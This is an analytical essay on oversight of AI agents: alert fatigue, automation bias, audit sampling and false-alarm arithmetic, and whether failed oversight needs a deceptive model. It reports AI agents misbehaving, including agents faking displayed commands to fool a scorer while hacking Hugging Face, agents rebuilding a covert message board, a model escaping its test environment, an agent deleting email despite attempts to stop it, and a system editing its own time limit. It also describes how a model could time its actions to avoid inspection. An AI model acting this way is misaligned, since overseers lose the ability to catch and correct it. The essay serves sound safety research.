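# Inattention, alert fatigue and automation bias in the monitoring of AI agents

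## How AI agents are monitored and where evidence goes unused

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or email. Companies now let agents work on live code, files and accounts. They record what the agents do, run software that flags suspicious actions, and ask people to approve or review some actions. This monitoring can fail even when nobody has tampered with it. A log may record a harmful action exactly, but no one opens it. Reviewers may miss a real alert among hundreds of false ones. Or a reviewer may look at a harmful action and let it pass because the software had not flagged it. Engineers and psychologists knew of such failures in cockpits, control rooms and hospitals long before AI agents existed, and much of the vocabulary for describing them comes from those settings.

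### What an agent does and who checks it

Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent works in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides this loop into planning, acting and observing. The model plans a step, acts through a tool, takes in the result and then plans the next step. Ordinary software called the harness turns the model's text into actions, feeds the results back and can hold an action until a person approves it. The full record of one run, with its inputs, reasoning, tool calls and outputs, is called a trajectory. The reasoning is often a chain of thought, which the model writes before it acts or answers.

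Older automation mostly followed a fixed procedure. Passi and Singh (2026) point out in *The Oversight Fallacy* that the user of an agent also hands over the choice of procedure, so a good-looking result can come from a bad method. They cite The AI Scientist, a system Sakana AI built to automate research. When experiments ran past their time limit during testing, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have shortened the experiment.

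People oversee agents in three main ways. Under approval, the harness stops before an action and a person allows or refuses it. OpenAI, for example, advertises that ChatGPT's agent mode asks permission before "actions of consequence". Under live monitoring, a person or a program follows the run and can halt it. An audit examines the trajectory after the run ends, which is too late to prevent problems in that run but may prevent them in later ones. Passi and Singh instead count approval prompts as part of real-time monitoring and treat "steering", which means setting permissions and limits before a run starts, as a separate practice.

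Much of the monitoring is automatic. A monitor is a program or AI model that scores an agent's actions or trajectories for signs of misbehaviour. A trusted monitor is a monitoring model, often weaker than the agent, that its operators are confident is not working against them. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI reported that its system for monitoring internal coding agents had covered tens of millions of trajectories in five months. About 1,000 conversations raised moderate-severity alerts, which human teams reviewed. Many of these came from staff deliberately provoking misbehaviour as a test. No real conversation reached the highest severity level. OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, but this comparison cannot reveal actions that both the monitor and the employees missed.

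### One deletion, followed through the pipeline

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to remove old test files from a project. The agent runs a delete command with too broad a pattern and also erases a folder of customer records on the same drive. In its final message, the agent correctly reports that the test files are gone. The steps between that command and someone stopping the agent make up the oversight pipeline, which runs from recording the agent's actions, through selection, flagging and review, to a decision to intervene.

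Monitoring starts with recording, and here the log holds the exact command. But Passi and Singh describe records scattered across plans, action traces, tool calls and memory, and Reid and colleagues list this as a risk wherever several agents share a task. The delete command may be in one log and the instruction that limited the job to test files in another. Neither looks wrong on its own, and when the record is fragmented like this, all the evidence exists but nobody has put it together.

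The record must then fall within coverage, the share of agent activity that any monitor or reviewer could see. A coverage gap exists if, for example, the agent ran on a laptop whose logs never reach the company's monitor. Auditors seldom have time to review all covered activity, so they select some runs. The sampling rate is the share of covered activity they select, and a sampling miss occurs if they don't select the run with the deletion.

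Even if a monitor receives the full delete command, it can score the command too low to trigger an alert, which is a missed detection. Its operators could lower the alert threshold, but that raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. Harmful deletions have a low base rate, meaning they make up a small share of all the cases examined, so even a small false positive rate can make most flags false. The monitor then has low precision, the share of flagged cases that are actually harmful.

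Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents act faster than human reviewers can scrutinise them. An alert can then wait unread in the queue. Even a reviewer who opens it may not read the log behind it. Passi and Singh describe a test in which a system of five agents had to work out which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words. When a log is that long, people check the answer without reading the log.

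In the biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did their fieldwork, leaving the agent's record unread would have let an error through. Researchers asked an agent to compare the movement of fruit flies with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group mean, so the result passed the automatic check, and the team found the shortcut only when it reviewed the agent's steps. This is a single case, but it shows that a record can contain the only evidence of an error.

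A reviewer who reads the right line can still misjudge it. The engineer may see the path of the customer folder and assume that the agent had a reason, or that the monitor would have caught anything serious. Most of the psychology described below concerns this kind of misjudgement.

A reviewer who judges a case correctly must still escalate it to a person or team with the authority to stop the agent. Escalation fails when no such route exists or when using it is risky for the reviewer. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom preferred to use tools for predicting reoffending even though they did not think them especially reliable, because using them lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions. A reviewer who can blame the monitor for a wrong "safe" verdict, but must answer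 alone for halting a project, has a similar incentive to defer to it.

The last requirement is time to act. ABS Group's *Unrealistic Monitoring Requirement*, an entry in a guide to the causes of industrial accidents, describes an operator who heard and understood a tank's level alarm, acknowledged it to silence the horn, and meant to come back to it. He was then distracted by another alarm, and the tank overflowed. A person monitoring a coding agent can have much less time, because a delete command may finish before they have read it. Intervening late may still save the backups or stop the agent from repeating the command elsewhere.

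In all of these failures, true evidence existed. In other failures, the evidence is missing, forged or misleading. It is missing if the agent deleted the files through a tool that keeps no log, and forged if someone, or the agent, rewrote the log afterwards. It is misleading if the chain of thought presents the customer folder as test data. Passi and Singh warn that models' accounts of their own steps are often inaccurate or incomplete in ways that are hard to detect. More reviewers or fewer false alarms would not help much against a forged log. One run can contain both kinds of problem, as the fly analysis did, with a misleading result and an accurate trace. A run counts as a case of unused evidence if some true record within somebody's reach would have been enough to show the harm.

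### Fatigue, inattention and deference

Alert fatigue is declining attention to alerts after many have proved false or unimportant. Eyer's *Alarm fatigue is an information architecture problem* (2026), a vendor's blog post and therefore a weak source, describes it as a filter that skilled operators develop as they learn from experience which alarms they can ignore. The filter also screens out some real early signals. On this account, the filtering is unconscious, so neither the operator nor the employer knows which alarms it screens out. Approval fatigue is the same decline in attention among people whom an agent repeatedly asks for permission. An engineer who has allowed forty harmless commands may allow the forty-first without reading it.

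People get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them. This vigilance decrement, which psychologists studied in radar operators during the Second World War, can occur without false alarms. Complacency is a separate problem in which an operator who has seen a machine work well checks it less, and so detects fewer of its malfunctions than someone doing the task by hand would. For this reason, Passi and Singh expect highly reliable agents to be harder to oversee than unreliable ones.

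Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's judgment, or the absence of an alert, over other available evidence. It produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a pilot on autopilot overlooks a drift in altitude that the altimeter plainly shows, because no warning has sounded. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, as when pilots in a simulator shut down the healthy engine because an automated checklist told them to. The engineer would make an omission error by overlooking the deletion because no alert came, and a commission error by approving it because the monitor labelled it safe, even though the customer folder's path was on the screen.

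Alert fatigue and automation bias involve opposite attitudes to the monitor, although both are easily classed as inattention. A reviewer with alert fatigue gives the monitor's alarms too little weight, while one with automation bias gives too much weight to its verdicts or its silence. The same person can do both in one afternoon. Cutting the number of alerts might reduce alert fatigue but worsen automation bias, because people tend to take the absence of alerts as a sign that nothing is wrong.

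### What counts as automation bias

Researchers disagree about where complacency ends and automation bias begins, and about what causes either. An influential definition comes from a 1998 study of pilots by Mosier and colleagues, who traced both omission and commission errors to using automated cues as a shortcut instead of actively searching for information. On this view, people make these errors mainly to save effort. Jovchevski and colleagues contrast this with an "overtrust" account, in which people believe the machine is more competent than it is, and they cite Parasuraman and Manzey for that account. However, the abstract of Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), emphasizes attention. It treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena, and finds complacency where manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's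 attention. The review can therefore support an explanation based on either trust or divided attention, depending on the passage cited.

Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, classify cases by the machine's error, with wrong advice triggering automation bias and missing advice revealing complacency. An engineer who overlooks the deletion because the monitor stayed silent is complacent under this scheme but shows automation bias under the definition of Mosier and colleagues. Anyone comparing rates of "automation bias" between studies has to check which definition each one used.

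The newest proposal, by Jovchevski and colleagues, separates weak from strong automation bias by how the user handles contrary evidence. In the weak form the user follows the system without checking, while in the strong form the user has attended to evidence against the system and still follows it. They associate the weak form with negligence and the strong form with deference, in which the user treats the system's judgement as more authoritative simply because it comes from the system.

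Both forms presuppose that contrary evidence was accessible, which excludes many cases. For Jovchevski and colleagues, evidence is accessible if a person with the expertise proper to the role could, with "optimal cognitive effort", recognise the contradiction, but not if workload or poor design makes the search unreasonably burdensome. They apply this to Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to generate lists of targets in Gaza. Some writers had called the analysts' quick approvals automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues reject that label where analysts had no reasonable time to verify anything, and call these cases wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system.

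Applied to AI agents, that argument would mean that many unread logs result from failures of staffing or design, which training reviewers could not fix. This seems right for a reviewer who has two minutes to read a 7,000-word log. But workload varies by degree, and Jovchevski and colleagues themselves report that Parasuraman and Manzey count it among the factors that strengthen or weaken the bias. It is not obvious how heavy a workload must be before it excuses the bias rather than worsening it.

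### When accepting the machine's verdict is reasonable

Checking takes enough time that a reviewer who checked everything would get through very little. Roughly, a check is worth making when the chance that the monitor's verdict is wrong, multiplied by the chance that the check would reveal the error and by the harm it would avert, outweighs the time and effort involved. By that rule, it is sensible to rely on the monitor's verdict for a change of indentation but probably not for the deletion of files that have no backup, even if the monitor is seldom wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to a system can be rational, especially when it reliably outperforms people on tasks they cannot verify in reasonable time.

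Judging someone complacent requires a standard for how often they should check the automation. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* provides one for a flight simulation by calculating the losses from different ways of dividing attention. In that model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, so a good track record does not always justify checking less often.

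Automation bias is harder to identify when a reviewer has doubts but defers anyway. A critic may say that reviewers who lack confidence in their own reading are rational to follow a system with a good record, so the strong form of the bias rarely occurs. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that whether trust is well calibrated depends on how the system actually performs, not on the user's confidence. They cite an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which pathologists replaced their own estimate with an AI's in 67 cases. The change helped in 29 cases and hurt in 38, and only the 38 count as bias. This is not a very convincing test of the individual decision, because the pathologists did the same thing in all 67 cases and could not tell at the time which changes would help.

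Their other answer is better. They imagine a loan officer who tentatively judges that an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy. An AI system rates the applicant high-risk, and the officer follows it because it is usually accurate, despite knowing that its data underrepresent gig workers. The officer's mistake is to rely on an average when they have a specific reason to distrust the system in this case. The engineer is in the same position if the monitor is nearly always right but is known to handle broad delete patterns badly, and the command on the screen contains one.

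## Whether a catastrophe through failed oversight requires a deceptive model

The agent that erased the customer records deceived nobody, yet no one stopped it in time. Well-known scenarios of AI catastrophe usually involve deception. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026), an essay on how badly people might handle artificial superintelligence (ASI), reviews several of these scenarios and finds that they repeatedly feature "stealth through normality", in which a dangerous system passes for an ordinary one.

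Deception here means acting to give overseers a false belief, for example by behaving well only because a situation looks like a test, or by forging a log. An agent that openly pursues a bad goal is dangerous but not deceptive.

The argument that failed oversight could end in catastrophe has five steps: training leaves a model with an unwanted disposition, tests before release do not remove it, the agent gets enough access to do harm, it acts and nobody stops it, and the harm grows beyond repair. Deception by the model would make each step more likely, but it is less clear that any step requires it.

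### From training to access

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how a deceptive disposition could survive training. Training searches through many policies, or ways of choosing actions, and keeps those that score well. A policy that seeks influence for its own sake would also score well, because doing what the trainers want is a good way to gain influence. Christiano thought it "very plausible" that training would find such policies by default, though he did not claim to know how often.

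Unwanted dispositions can also have more ordinary causes, such as a bug. The essay on low-competence failures describes one at OpenAI that flipped the sign of a model's reward. Labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to produce as much of it as possible. The team was asleep and noticed the problem only when the run had finished.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation non-profit METR, gives a more recent example in an interview (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Ajeya Cotra*, 2026). She helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills in July 2026. She cites an estimate that 30–40% of the problems in the test were impossible, and OpenAI had trained the agents to be very persistent. Cotra thinks punishing models for failing at impossible tasks was a large part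 of why these agents cheated.

Tired overseers may help to create a bad disposition in a model. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out that developers commonly train models on human feedback, and that a tired person quickly approves any plan that reads fluently. If training counts such approvals as successes, it can push the model towards confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, even if nobody intends it. The paper presents this effect as a possibility, not a finding.

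Testing gives deceptive systems an advantage. Christiano argues that if developers give more power to systems that "seem nice and straightforward", seeming so becomes the best strategy for a system that seeks influence. But tests also miss behavior that the system isn't hiding. Mitchell and colleagues note that no one can list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, and that most companies deploying agents cannot afford to test long tasks thoroughly.

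Cotra describes an intermediate case. Suppose a monitor catches some agents cheating during training, and the developers delete those runs and continue. The runs in which the monitor missed the cheating remain, and training may in effect reward that cheating. The model's cheating would then tend to escape that monitor, even if the model never planned to fool anyone. Behaviour that is hard to detect therefore doesn't prove that the model intended to hide it.

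Christiano expects influence-seeking systems to gain access by being useful and looking innocuous. People also grant access without any such effort from the system. According to the low-competence essay, the director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, whose job was to think about this kind of risk, connected an AI agent to her real email account without being tricked into it. The agent began deleting messages despite her attempts to stop it, and she had to run to her computer to halt it.

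### Acting without being stopped

To stop an agent, a company needs a true record of what the agent did, someone or something that examines the record and judges it correctly, and a person with authority who acts in time. If any of these is missing, the agent carries on. Successful deception corrupts the record or the judgement, but an agent can also carry on without deceiving anyone, either because nobody opens the record or because someone reads it, understands it and decides that the work can continue.

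Attempted deception is not sufficient for a catastrophe through failed oversight. During the Hugging Face attack, agents learned to run one command while showing a different one in their transcripts, and Cotra's team found at least 96 transcripts where they did this. But the agents did not tamper with their chain of thought, where investigators could read their plans to fake commands just before they did so.

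The agents meant these fakes to fool an automated scorer, which they believed would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. (OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check.) Cotra says they seemed "completely uninterested in covering their tracks" when it came to people, yet people still failed to stop them. Singh (2026) reports in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* that, weeks before the breach, OpenAI's security staff had found agents using a shared software service as a message board and had advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

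The case involves some deception, since a human reading the transcripts would have seen the faked commands too. But neither Cotra nor Singh suggests that people let the evaluation continue because of the fakes. The case is therefore a real example of the fourth step in which deceiving the overseers played no evident part.

### When the harm outgrows repair

The last step is the hardest to reach without a deceptive model. On Christiano's account, an influence-seeking system has reason to behave well as long as people could recover from its misbehaviour, and to stop once they could not. Accidents are not timed this way, so one will probably happen while people can still switch the system off and restore the backups, and broken software does not resist repair. Christiano says his scenario differs from normal accidents because powerful influence-seeking systems remain afterwards and people probably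 cannot get rid of them.

He does describe mechanisms that could do permanent damage without a plan behind them. One begins when a war, natural disaster or cyberattack pushes a few automated systems outside the conditions they were built to handle. They fail, which makes the disturbance worse and causes more systems to fail. This requires a society that depends heavily on automation and cannot quickly do without it.

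The other mechanism is slow. Companies and governments use AI to pursue things they can measure, such as lower reported crime, instead of what they want, such as less crime. People grow richer for a while, experts disagree about whether anything is wrong, and everyone may never agree that something is. No model needs to scheme from the start, because deception emerges through trial and error. For example, a police force that optimises for the public's sense of security will eventually hide its failures, because hiding them works.

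The low-competence essay goes further and describes a scenario in which AI systems never hide. They work with human sympathisers on a virus, and some of the work appears in public blog posts, but the people who could intervene are busy or have heard that the concern is overblown. One commenter replies that without superintelligence a disaster that kills everyone is much less likely, and that a smaller one could wreck chip factories or research laboratories and leave survivors. That seems right about extinction, although the smaller disaster would still be a catastrophe. Deception seems to matter more for whether the resulting harm is permanent than for whether an agent gets away with a single harmful act.

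### The case that failures teach

If inattention alone can let serious harm through, the risk of catastrophe depends heavily on whether the inattention lasts. One view is that it corrects itself because people see failures and learn from them. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a long-held belief that politicians and the public "would be jolted into action" once the harms were real rather than predicted. The post reaffirms that belief and suggests that the Hugging Face attack "might well be the jolt society needs", but it also complains that society is mostly not waking up.

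This view is most convincing when agents hide nothing, because each failure then leaves an accurate record that investigators can use to find out what went wrong. Mitchell and colleagues reject the view but fairly describe a version of it, in which users will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines and autocomplete.

Some of what followed the attack fits. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026), an essay on why only some AI incidents draw a response, reports that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own data, and that it found three similar incidents. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its records. Singh adds that both companies have promised outside evaluators about as much access as employees have, and that OpenAI says it is clarifying who can stop an evaluation. OpenAI also paused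 some of its training. Anthropic's search is the most telling response, because the company began looking for a problem after it had harmed a different company.

The record before July 2026 is much less encouraging. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists incidents that might have served as warnings and did not:

- In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to automate 80–90% of the work in several successful operations. The story made front pages, and within a month the urgency had gone.
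- Between December 2025 and February 2026 an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records. Few people noticed.
- In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had broken out of its test environment and posted on public web pages. The disclosure was deep inside a 244-page document.

The essay suggests that people take incidents seriously when a body with authority says that they matter. The first incident on the list fits this poorly, because Anthropic publicised it and newspapers covered it, but little lasting change followed. The main result in Washington was one subdued hearing that also dealt with quantum computing. Human attackers also directed the first two incidents, so they are better evidence about the public's interest in AI misuse than about whether companies learn to watch their own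 agents. The Mythos escape is the closest precedent for the Hugging Face attack, and outsiders seem to have learned very little from it.

Early reactions to the attack itself were uneven too. A week later, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* found that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the attack's implications. When OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman visited Congress, the attack did "not really" come up, according to a reporter's notes in the newsletter *AI #179 Part 2*.

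People who notice a failure can also draw the wrong lesson from it. Cotra saw pressure to stop testing models' hacking abilities, and met people in Washington whose instinct was to punish the model. Stopping the tests will reduce the number of failures a company records without making its agents safer.

### The case that pressure keeps inattention in place

The opposing view is that operators often know they are not watching closely enough and have reasons to continue. The most obvious reason is competition. Cotra says development is so fast that companies "are forced to cut all manner of corners", and she expects it to get faster. The low-competence essay describes a scenario in which companies decline to use safety techniques because they add 2% to costs. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano agreed with an audience member that people have a better chance of understanding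 AI systems when there are fewer of them and more human labour goes into each. A company racing to deploy thousands of agents is moving away from both conditions.

Habit has a subtler effect. Singh draws on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, in which people repeatedly judged technical problems manageable, and each decision to proceed became a reason to accept the next problem. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Singh sees the same danger when a company treats fixing a broken service as enough reason to restart work. After OpenAI closed the vulnerability it had identified and resumed its evaluations, the agents set up another message board.

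Vaughan's account is a better reply to the optimists than saying that people forget. In her account, people notice each problem but conclude from surviving it that the system can cope, so a near miss can make them more confident as easily as more cautious.

Mitchell and colleagues add that supervising agents erodes the skills needed to supervise them ("oversight degrades the overseer"). They reject the comparison with search engines because a search engine returns a result for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as a plan unfolds. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. They are more confident of a lasting decline in skill than their evidence justifies, since that evidence rests partly on self-reports and on early measurements of brain activity in people writing essays. They and Singh are also not fully independent sources,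 because Passi and Singh wrote *The Oversight Fallacy* together.

Defenders of the learning view can still answer that correction could come from outside the companies. Cotra observes that the public and governments have far less reason to race than AI companies do. But they also know far less about what is happening, so this answer works only if they hear about near misses.

### The case that inattention mainly helps a deceiver

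A third group worries about inattention chiefly because it lowers the skill a deceptive model would need. The low-competence essay says that "ordinary chess is sufficient against an opponent who keeps forgetting the rules", and argues that most takeover stories need a brilliant AI only because they assume reasonably competent defenders.

A rough calculation shows how much inattention could reduce the deception a model needs. Suppose a harmful plan takes ten actions, a competent reviewer examines each action with probability *a*, and the model's concealment fools that reviewer with probability *k*. The reviewer then catches any one action with probability *a*(1 − *k*), and if the actions are independent, the whole plan goes undetected with probability [1 − *a*(1 − *k*)]¹⁰. If reviewers examine every action, the concealment must work about 93% of the time for the plan to have an even chance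 of going undetected. If they examine one action in five, it must work about two-thirds of the time. If they examine one in fifteen, the plan has about an even chance without any concealment.

The numbers are invented, but they show how an agent that hides nothing is the limiting case of a deceptive agent that is bad at concealment. More attention therefore helps against both kinds of agent, at least until concealment becomes nearly perfect.

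The argument for prioritizing deceptive models is that future models may deliberately exploit gaps in oversight. Mitchell and colleagues write that if an agent can predict what an overseer is unlikely to inspect, it can choose its plans, explanations or timing to avoid detection. Cotra thinks the agents in the Hugging Face attack might have gone much further if they had kept in mind that people could be watching, and she expects later models to be more aware of people.

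The best-documented case of agents escaping control involved almost no effort to hide from humans. But incidents become public when someone discovers them, so successful deceptions will be missing from the public record. Past incidents can therefore show that deception is unnecessary without showing that it is rare.

### Speed and near misses

Which view is right depends partly on how fast harm becomes irreversible and on whether anyone notices near misses. Operators can learn from harm that builds slowly, but if harm becomes permanent within minutes, they can learn only from near misses. If nobody notices those, the learning view is wrong. Christiano adds that if people are good at stopping small failures early, they "may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all". Competent everyday oversight could therefore leave a company with less experience of serious trouble.

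Slow harm supports the optimists' case less than one might expect, because although it allows time for correction, it also lets each step look normal. In Vaughan's account, this is how deviance becomes routine. The two views differ on what happens after people notice a near miss. The learning view predicts that people will keep watching more closely, while the pressure view predicts that they will fix the problem and then return to the old workload.

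A capable deceptive model could influence both variables by avoiding near misses and waiting for a moment when the harm would be quick and permanent. This is why Cotra calls the Hugging Face attack possibly "the clearest warning shot we ever get". The agents hacked an outside company without much need to, and that led to the investigation. Agents that quietly took over computing resources inside their own developer might leave no outside victim to raise the alarm.

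Each view can be tested. If companies learn from failures, the time between the first accurate record of a problem and someone's intervention should shorten from one incident to the next, including at companies that have had no incident of their own. Anthropic's search of its data supports this view, while the return of the message board at OpenAI is evidence against it. If pressure dominates, the time reviewers spend on each action should keep falling as agents multiply, even after a scare. A company that kept its review capacity in proportion to its number of agents for a year or more, and accepted later releases as a result, would be good evidence against the pressure view. A pause of a few weeks is weaker evidence, because the company can resume with the same number of reviewers.

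Testing the third view would take an experiment in which researchers tell one agent to do a harmful task secretly and another to do it openly, and vary how busy the reviewers are. If overwork helps the secretive agent far more than the open one, inattention matters mainly as an aid to deception. If both get through about equally often once reviewers are overloaded, inattention is dangerous by itself. METR already works with companies to try to get bad behaviour past their monitoring systems, and could include this comparison in those tests.

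## The arithmetic of sampling, false alarms and limited attention

If people read only a small part of an agent's record, they can miss what it did even when it hid nothing. How likely they are to miss it depends on quantities a company can choose or at least estimate, such as how many runs it audits, how often its monitor raises a false alarm, and how many alerts its reviewers can handle in a day.

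### Auditing runs at random

Suppose auditors pick runs at random at a sampling rate *s*, and an auditor who reads a harmful run recognises it with probability *d*. The audit then catches any one harmful run with probability *sd*. If the agent misbehaves in *k* runs, and the audits are independent of each other, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *sd*)ᵏ

With a sampling rate of 1% and five harmful runs, auditors who recognise every harmful run they read have a 4.9% chance of catching the agent (1 − 0.99⁵). If they recognise only 60%, the chance falls to 3.0% (1 − 0.994⁵). If half of the agent's runs also happen on machines whose logs never reach the company, it falls to 1.5%.

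These imperfect auditors would have an even chance of catching the agent only if it misbehaved in about 116 runs, or if the company audited 22% of runs instead of 1%. Random audits are therefore reasonably good at finding misbehavior that an agent repeats often. They will soon sample a forbidden shortcut that an agent takes in every tenth run, but they will almost certainly miss a single deletion of customer records.

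The formula assumes that an auditor who misses one harmful run is no more likely to miss the next. That may be wrong if all five runs contain the same confusing command. At a 1% sampling rate this hardly matters, because auditors will rarely see more than one of the five. If they read every run, the formula gives a 99% chance of catching the agent. But if the auditors all understand the command the same way, so that they either recognise it every time or never do, the chance is only 60%, and no amount of sampling can raise it further.

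### A flood of false alarms

Companies use monitors so that people don't have to search at random. At a hypothetical company, agents produce 1,000,000 trajectories a day, of which 10 are bad. The company's monitor flags 90% of the bad ones and only 0.1% of the harmless ones. It raises 9 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones a day, so its precision is 9 in 1,009, or about 0.9%.

Reviewers have time to read 200 of these alerts, chosen at random, and they recognise 70% of the real cases they read. On average, they read 1.8 real alerts and catch 1.25 of the 10 bad trajectories. Of the rest, the monitor misses one, the reviewers misjudge about half of one, and about seven are flagged but never read.

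The monitor is still very useful. If the reviewers had picked 200 trajectories at random from the million, they would have caught about one bad trajectory every two years. Whether catching 1.25 out of 10 is enough depends on whether the bad trajectories are related. The reviewers have about a 74% chance of catching at least one on a given day, so if all ten come from one faulty agent, they will probably find it soon and can stop the rest. If the ten are unrelated, most of the harm will still happen.

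The general formula for precision is

precision = *bt* / [*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*]

where *b* is the base rate, *t* the share of bad cases that the monitor flags and *f* its false positive rate. When bad cases are rare, *f* dominates. For half of the alerts in the example to be real, the monitor could flag only about 9 harmless trajectories in a million. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that looks for break-ins to computer systems, and concluded that the false alarm rate limits such software more than its ability to spot intrusions.

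Published tests of agent monitors tend to understate the share of alerts that would be false in practice, because their test sets contain so many bad cases. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. They then calculated how their own detectors would perform if attacks were rarer. One detector scored a randomly chosen attacked run above a randomly chosen harmless one 88% of the time. If 2% of runs were attacked, it would raise 203 alerts per 1,000 runs, about 12 false for each true one. If 0.1% were attacked, 0.4% of its alerts would be true.

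*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives a similar example for a detector of agent task failures. The detector's precision was at least 97% on a test set in which 87% of runs were failures, but it would be 6% if only 1% of runs failed.

The choice of harmless cases matters about as much as their number. At a 2% attack rate, the precision of Abbasi and colleagues' detector was 11.7% when the harmless cases were ordinary runs and 3.9% when they were all "hard negatives", the difficult harmless cases in the benchmark. With the same monitor, an engineering team whose legitimate work includes deleting databases will get many more false alarms than a team that writes documentation.

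People also disagree about what a realistic base rate is. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting rogue agents, reports that about 60% of one AI monitor's alerts would be real at "realistic base rates", meaning that 8.1% of runs are rogue. That monitor flagged 5.6% of harmless runs. If one run in a thousand were rogue, the same error rates would mean that only 1.7% of its alerts were real. Even one in a thousand may be too high for ordinary office work. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that in one large corporate network, only about 0.01% of daily security alerts were linked to true attacks, far below the 0.9% in the invented example.

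Compared with these measurements, a false positive rate of 0.1% looks optimistic, and it is also hard to verify. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors raised no false alarms on 825 harmless runs, but a test that small cannot rule out a true rate of 0.4%, which would mean 4,000 false alerts a day in the example.

Monitoring agents doesn't always produce too many alerts. OpenAI's figures for its internal coding agents, reported by SecurityBrief New Zealand, work out to at most one moderate-severity alert per 10,000 trajectories, or about seven a day. People can read that many properly, although the monitor may have missed some bad trajectories.

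### Ranking, thresholds and staff

The company in the example could hire more reviewers, change the monitor's threshold or read the most suspicious alerts first. The table shows what each change would do if reviewers still recognise 70% of the real cases they read. The detection rates at the new thresholds and the quality of the ranking are also invented.

| Change | Alerts a day | Real alerts read | Bad trajectories caught |
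|---|---|---|---|
| None: reviewers read 200 alerts at random | 1,009 | 1.8 | 1.25 |
| Staff double and read 400 at random | 1,009 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Lower threshold: monitor flags 99% of bad and 1% of harmless cases | 10,010 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| Higher threshold: monitor flags 60% of bad and about 0.02% of harmless cases | 200 | 6 | 4.2 |
| Reviewers read the 200 highest-scoring alerts, which include 6 of the 9 real ones | 1,009 | 6 | 4.2 |
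| Enough staff to read every alert | 1,009 | 9 | 6.3 |

Lowering the threshold makes the company much less safe, even though the monitor now flags nearly every bad trajectory. Reviewers catch about a ninth as many as before because they have to find the real alerts among 10,000 false ones. A manager who looked only at the monitor's detection rate would think this was an improvement.

Whether the company ranks the alerts or raises the threshold, people here read the same 200 most suspicious cases. A ranked queue also keeps the other three real alerts, so someone with spare time or investigating an incident can still find them. With a higher threshold, those three trajectories never produce an alert. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* recommends choosing the threshold according to how many alerts the operations team can handle, which is sensible as long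 as the company knows that real failures below the threshold will produce no alert.

Ranking helps only if real alerts tend to score higher than false ones. Otherwise, the reviewers catch 1.25 real cases, as they would with a random queue. If the ranking is good, extra staff catch fewer real cases than the original staff, because the remaining alerts contain fewer of them. Doubling the staff doubles the catch in a random queue, but in the ranked queue it could raise the catch from 4.2 to 6.3 at most.

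Reviewers could also skim all 1,009 alerts, but in an eight-hour day this would cut the time for each from 2.4 minutes to about half a minute. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues against reviewing every action equally, because doing so keeps up "the appearance of equal scrutiny" while each case gets less attention. It cites a 2025 result in which sending only selected cases to people improved the true-positive rate by about 15 percent at the same false-positive rate.

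The case for skimming is a little stronger. Skimming everything would beat reading 200 random alerts if reviewers recognised more than 14% of real cases with half a minute per alert. To beat the ranked queue, they would have to recognise more than 47%. That might be possible when the alert shows a single delete command, but it seems hopeless if they have to read a 7,000-word log.

### Alerts that wait too long

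If an agent can act while an alert waits for review, a reviewer who reads every alert may still read some too late. Suppose one reviewer takes two minutes per alert on average, or 30 alerts an hour. Under the usual textbook assumptions that alerts arrive at random and review times vary, the average time from alert to decision is 1/(30 − *a*) hours, where *a* is the average number of alerts arriving each hour. That is 10 minutes at 24 alerts an hour and a full hour at 29. At 30 or more, the backlog keeps growing.

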